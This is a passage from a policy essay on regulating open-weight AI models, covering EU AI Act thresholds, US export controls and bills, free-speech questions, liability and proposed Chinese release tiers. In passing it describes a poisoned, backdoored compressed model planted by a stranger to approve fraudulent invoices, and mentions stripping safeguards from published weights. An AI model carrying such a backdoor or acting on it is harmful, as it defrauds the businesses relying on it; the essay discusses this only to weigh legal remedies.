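The models most relevant to fraud and to home users are far below the threshold. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, one fourteenth of the threshold. The altered Llama that gave would-be fraudsters the most usable answers in the British study was that size, and the bookkeeper's compressed model probably would be too.

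The stranger who poisoned her copy has no duties under these rules either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Planting a backdoor takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies from regulation meant for large developers, which seems right, but it also means this part of the Act offers no protection against a malicious derivative.

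European users are also worse off if developers avoid the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to people or companies based there, though a business elsewhere may build the model into a product that Europeans use. Meta's earlier complaints about unpredictable European regulation were mainly about data protection, so the exclusion can't be blamed entirely on the AI Act.

### Banning a use instead of a model

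An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission announced the ban, which amends the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban depends on what an AI system is for, so the maker of such an app breaks it whether the app runs on an open image model or a hosted one. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices.

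The rule can reach the companies that make these apps and, through those companies, the shops that sell the apps. It has little effect on other people, since a photographer or a medical illustrator can keep using the same image model. The rule is weakest against private users, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal activity. A teenager who runs an open image model at home to humiliate a classmate is subject to criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027. In the United States, publishing them is already a federal crime under the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

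A similar ban would do less to prevent fraud. A nudification app advertises its purpose, but the scam workers in Southeast Asia used ChatGPT to translate and polish their messages, and no regulator could ban using AI for translation and editing. Lawmakers can instead prohibit the deception itself. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, that would forbid using AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud. It would also require people to disclose when a call or text message uses AI to imitate a human. As of February, the bill had only been introduced.

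The bill clearly covers the false grandson, but defrauding someone by electronic message is already a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The main obstacle for police is the lack of a suspect they can arrest. A fraudster also won't obey a duty to disclose, although an honest company with an automated phone service will. The bill could still help if it led to more investigations.

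The man who trained the bookkeeper's model to approve his company's invoices committed ordinary fraud, and someone who hides a password-stealing program in a download breaks hacking laws. To catch either, investigators need to know who uploaded the file. Hubs are therefore a more promising place for regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires them to accept reports of illegal content, and a hub that knows about such content and leaves it up can become liable. But nobody could report the bookkeeper's model until somebody noticed that it was poisoned. Requiring hubs to keep reliable records of uploaders, at least for popular files, would help investigators find culprits. It would also take anonymity away from honest volunteers, some of whom have reason to fear their governments.

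Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. This could cover a business that sets up a chatbot to exploit its customers, provided the business has a presence in Europe and somebody can prove the harm.

### American export law and published weights

Export controls are federal rules on moving goods, technology and information across borders. According to Cremean (2026), controls under the Export Control Reform Act must balance the risk that AI developed in America can strengthen foreign armies and competitors against the drawbacks of overzealous controls. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country.

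In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. As WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, it covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The rule exempted "published" weights, which in export law means weights available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, so whether an open-weight model qualified depended partly on the licence it was released under.

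Under the rule, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign partner, but not to publish them for the whole world. This exemption follows the general principle in American export law that public information can be exported freely. It also meant that the rule couldn't have limited the danger of open release, which it wasn't meant to do. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and nothing has replaced it.

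Two Chinese lawyers quoted by Jamestown, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, wrote in June 2026 that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face still counts as publication under American law. They concluded that this makes open models a channel of "technological spillover" that is hard to block under the American system.

#### The June order against Anthropic

The government has been more willing to apply export law to hosted models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls almost three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

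The order rested on a doubtful reading of the law, because customers of a hosted model send text and get text back but never receive the weights. If that exchange counts as an export, the government has a great deal of power over hosted services and almost none over published files, so a company that wanted to escape such orders would have a reason to publish its weights. Developers in other countries carried on while the American models were restricted. Lawfare noted that a Chinese lab released an open model the day after the order.

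#### Where export controls could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is before publication, when a single company holds the weights and can be ordered not to release them. This would require ending the exemption for published weights, or at least applying it only after release, and it would work only on developers within reach of US law.

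Governments can also restrict access to hardware. Few organisations can train a leading model or run the largest ones without thousands of advanced chips, and those chips come from a handful of companies. But chip controls may have encouraged open release. Jamestown describes Chinese companies as making up for scarce computing power by publishing models that developers around the world then improve. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has 5% of America's computing power. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models directly. Tightening chip controls to slow Chinese AI could therefore lead to more open models, at least for a while.

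The companies that rent out models are a third possible place to intervene. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail and focusing instead on the firms that provide access, which are often in the best position to act. Like other controls on cloud companies, this approach would miss a gang that runs a small model on its own machines.

A broader objection, published in Just Security, is that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. The controls would deprive legitimate users abroad, such as a hospital in Kenya, of a useful tool while doing little about fraud and other misuse inside the United States. This objection is strong for ordinary models but weaker for a model that could help design a virus, because stopping even some of the people who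 might use it that way would justify considerable inconvenience.

### Proposals against Chinese models

The American proposals of 2026 would instead restrict Chinese open models coming into the country. None had become law by early December. Lawfare reports that in the summer the Treasury Secretary called sanctions an option, and that another proposal would have made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Jamestown also describes proposals to ban models by country of origin and to require labels showing where a model was made.

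Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what form a ban on open weights would take and whether anyone could implement it. Whether a ban would work depends on whom it targets. Liability for hosting the weights would work quickly against companies such as Fireworks and Together AI, because they have offices, bank accounts and lawyers. A ban on using them would work against banks and hospitals, because they face inspections. Neither measure would work against a person who already has Qwen on a laptop, or against a scam compound in Cambodia.

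A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Llama was developed in California, but DeepSeek trained a version of it on answers from R1, so that version learned some of its behaviour from a Chinese model. A rule covering every model trained on Chinese models' output would be nearly impossible to check. A rule based only on who published the weights would miss a copy of Qwen that an American start-up had renamed. Requiring a label would be less burdensome than a ban and would leave the choice to the buyer, but it would also require a definition of a Chinese model.

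A ban would change nothing for the pensioner, and it might lead more people like the bookkeeper to get copies from strangers because the official files would be gone from American hubs. The case for restrictions is stronger for government offices and power companies, where a slanted or insecure model could do serious damage and the state can enforce its rules.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead handle the risk through mandatory safety testing, as with any other model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should still be subject to the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. This approach is fairer because a badly made American model would have to meet the same standard. However, a Chinese developer with no American business could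 ignore the test, and the government would again have to decide whether to punish Americans for using the developer's model.

### Bills that would let Washington block a model

Several bills in Congress would regulate the most advanced models wherever they come from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

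| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Revised bill |

The MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Its July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. It lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as its sponsor.

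The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks on developers' work. It would also create civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention open weights, but the emergency power would work differently on them. If a hosted model turned out to help with attacks on power stations, officials could order it offline the same day. To stop an open model, they would have to act before publication, when nobody outside the company could use it and the danger might not yet look immediate. If they waited for proof, the order would bind the developer and American hosts but not the people who already had copies.

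Congress could solve this by having the regulator assess the danger of publishing weights before they come out, based on what a well-equipped attacker could do with them after removing the safeguards. As with company tiers, much would depend on the burden of proof. The regulator might approve no powerful open models if it required proof of safety, but it might approve some it later regretted if it needed proof of danger before refusing.

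An earlier House draft, analysed in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), relied more on inspection. Auditors would examine developers twice a year. They could refer violations to state and federal prosecutors, and would have to if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Two of the draft's main sections would expire after three years. An expiry date is sensible for rules on a fast-moving technology, but it suits open weights badly because a model approved under a mistaken rule will still be in circulation after the rule expires.

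These bills could protect a great many people from a rare disaster. They would not have helped the pensioner or the bookkeeper, but it would be a mistake to judge them by that. The burden on lawful users would depend on where the regulator set the threshold for requiring approval. If only a few models a year needed approval, most universities and small companies would notice little more than a delay. If the threshold fell as computing got cheaper, developers might stop publishing mid-sized models rather than pay for approval.

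### Are weights speech?

An American law that requires a licence to publish may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals panel ruled for him, finding that the program's source code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection even though it also performed a function.

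That ruling has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it. The full court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his code, according to a Lawfare article. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The article argues against a general right to distribute weights, and the way weights differ from source code supports that argument. A programmer can read Snuffle's source code to learn how Bernstein thought encryption should work, but people don't read the trillion numbers in a Moonshot model to learn the company's ideas. They want the weights for what they do when a computer runs them. A court that took this view could treat weights more like a machine than a book.

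Another Lawfare article takes the opposing view, pointing out that a large language model learns from a corpus of speech and that its weights reflect statistical patterns in that corpus. Developers also choose what a model will say, as newspaper editors do, and researchers exchange weights to share their results. The point about research is the more persuasive, because a scientist who can't share the object she studied can't fully report her work. It supports protecting some publication, particularly in research, more clearly than it supports a right for every company to release every model.

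Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. The government could defend a rule based on a model's ability to help make a virus on similar grounds. A rule against models that repeat Chinese government views would be much harder to defend, because it would target the views in their output.

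Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme is therefore sound whichever side is right. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and required that the filmmaker get a prompt decision from a court. For weights, similar protections might include a clear list of forbidden abilities, a deadline of a few weeks and a judge with access to the secret test results. These would make an unjustified ban less likely, but they would also make it harder to hold back a model on suspicion alone, which some supporters of licensing want to do.

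### Safe harbour and liability

The law can also reward developers for publishing. The leading American labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which makes it risky for competitors to agree on almost anything. A safe harbour protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions, and the Manhattan Institute would make regular open releases one of those conditions.

This would reach only companies that want the protection, and it would not bind foreign developers. It is still the only proposal here that could help if China kept publishing, because it aims to give people an American alternative instead of taking models away. But labs allowed to cooperate on security would also find it easier to cooperate on prices, and each release would add another model whose safeguards people can remove.

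Congress could ask for more in return, such as the signed files and official compressed versions that would have protected the bookkeeper. Providing these would cost a lab very little.

An antitrust safe harbour wouldn't protect a developer from a lawsuit by someone harmed by its model. Suing would be hard anyway. A victim would have to find out which model the criminal had used, which is rarely possible, and then persuade a court that the developer was responsible for the criminal's actions. If courts did hold developers responsible for every misuse, only the richest companies would risk publishing weights.

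In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a model shared by a volunteer, but a company that builds that model into a product it sells can be liable.

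This gives businesses a reason to check the models they use, which is probably the most useful effect liability can have on poisoned downloads. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money paid on a false invoice, or the loss of data used for work. The bookkeeper would have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law, and she had no contract with the stranger.

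### China's proposed tiers

China has detailed rules for AI services offered to its public, but no statute on when a company may publish weights. Webster thinks the government could still stop Chinese companies from releasing models "through legal or other means", and infers that it found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

Several legal scholars want formal tiers. The clearest scheme comes from Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented it in May at a discussion that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court had organised. Jamestown describes it:

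| Kind of technology | What Chen proposes |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer registers it with the authorities |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core to national security | No open release, or only a limited one under strict control |

Huang Li, another scholar, would add a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second criterion is so broad that, read literally, it would have barred GLM-5.3, which specialists used to find flaws before its release, and many older programming models. Defenders as well as attackers would then lose the use of these models.

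These are suggestions, though some have official backing. A major state research fund supported Huang's work, and by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to the public. The "Model Law" on AI, despite its title, is a reference for future legislation that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote without being asked by any part of the government. The Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting their best models are stronger evidence that officials are interested. The participants discussed options, but as far as is known the ministry imposed no rule. The export controls Beijing published in October were a draft.

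Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown on open models, because China's internet is already so heavily monitored that people would struggle to reach a large audience even with a model's help. He finds it more plausible that open models will one day be good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests and change officials' minds. A Z.ai engineer told Jamestown that publishing weights changes little for now, because most people lack the computers to run the largest models and the United States has stronger models of its own.

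Chinese tiers would not have helped the pensioner or the bookkeeper, for the same reason that American licensing would not have. The tiers would hurt foreign users more than Chinese ones. The middle tier's export controls could stop a company in Jakarta or Berlin from using next year's Qwen, while companies in Shanghai still could. The countries that have built their national models on Chinese weights would bear those losses.

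These limits could matter a great deal for rarer dangers. Suppose ten companies (four American, five Chinese and one European) could each train a model dangerously good at designing viruses, and each independently had a 30% chance of publishing its model within a year.

| Countries that forbid publication | Chance that at least one company publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| The United States only | 88% |
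| China only | 83% |
| The United States and China | 30% |

Bans in both countries together greatly lower the chance that the model becomes public, while a ban in only one hardly lowers it, although it may delay release and give defenders time. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a ban in one country might make publishing more attractive to developers elsewhere or persuade their governments to follow. If China kept its best weights at home only for commercial advantage, it could drop the rule as soon as publishing suited it again.
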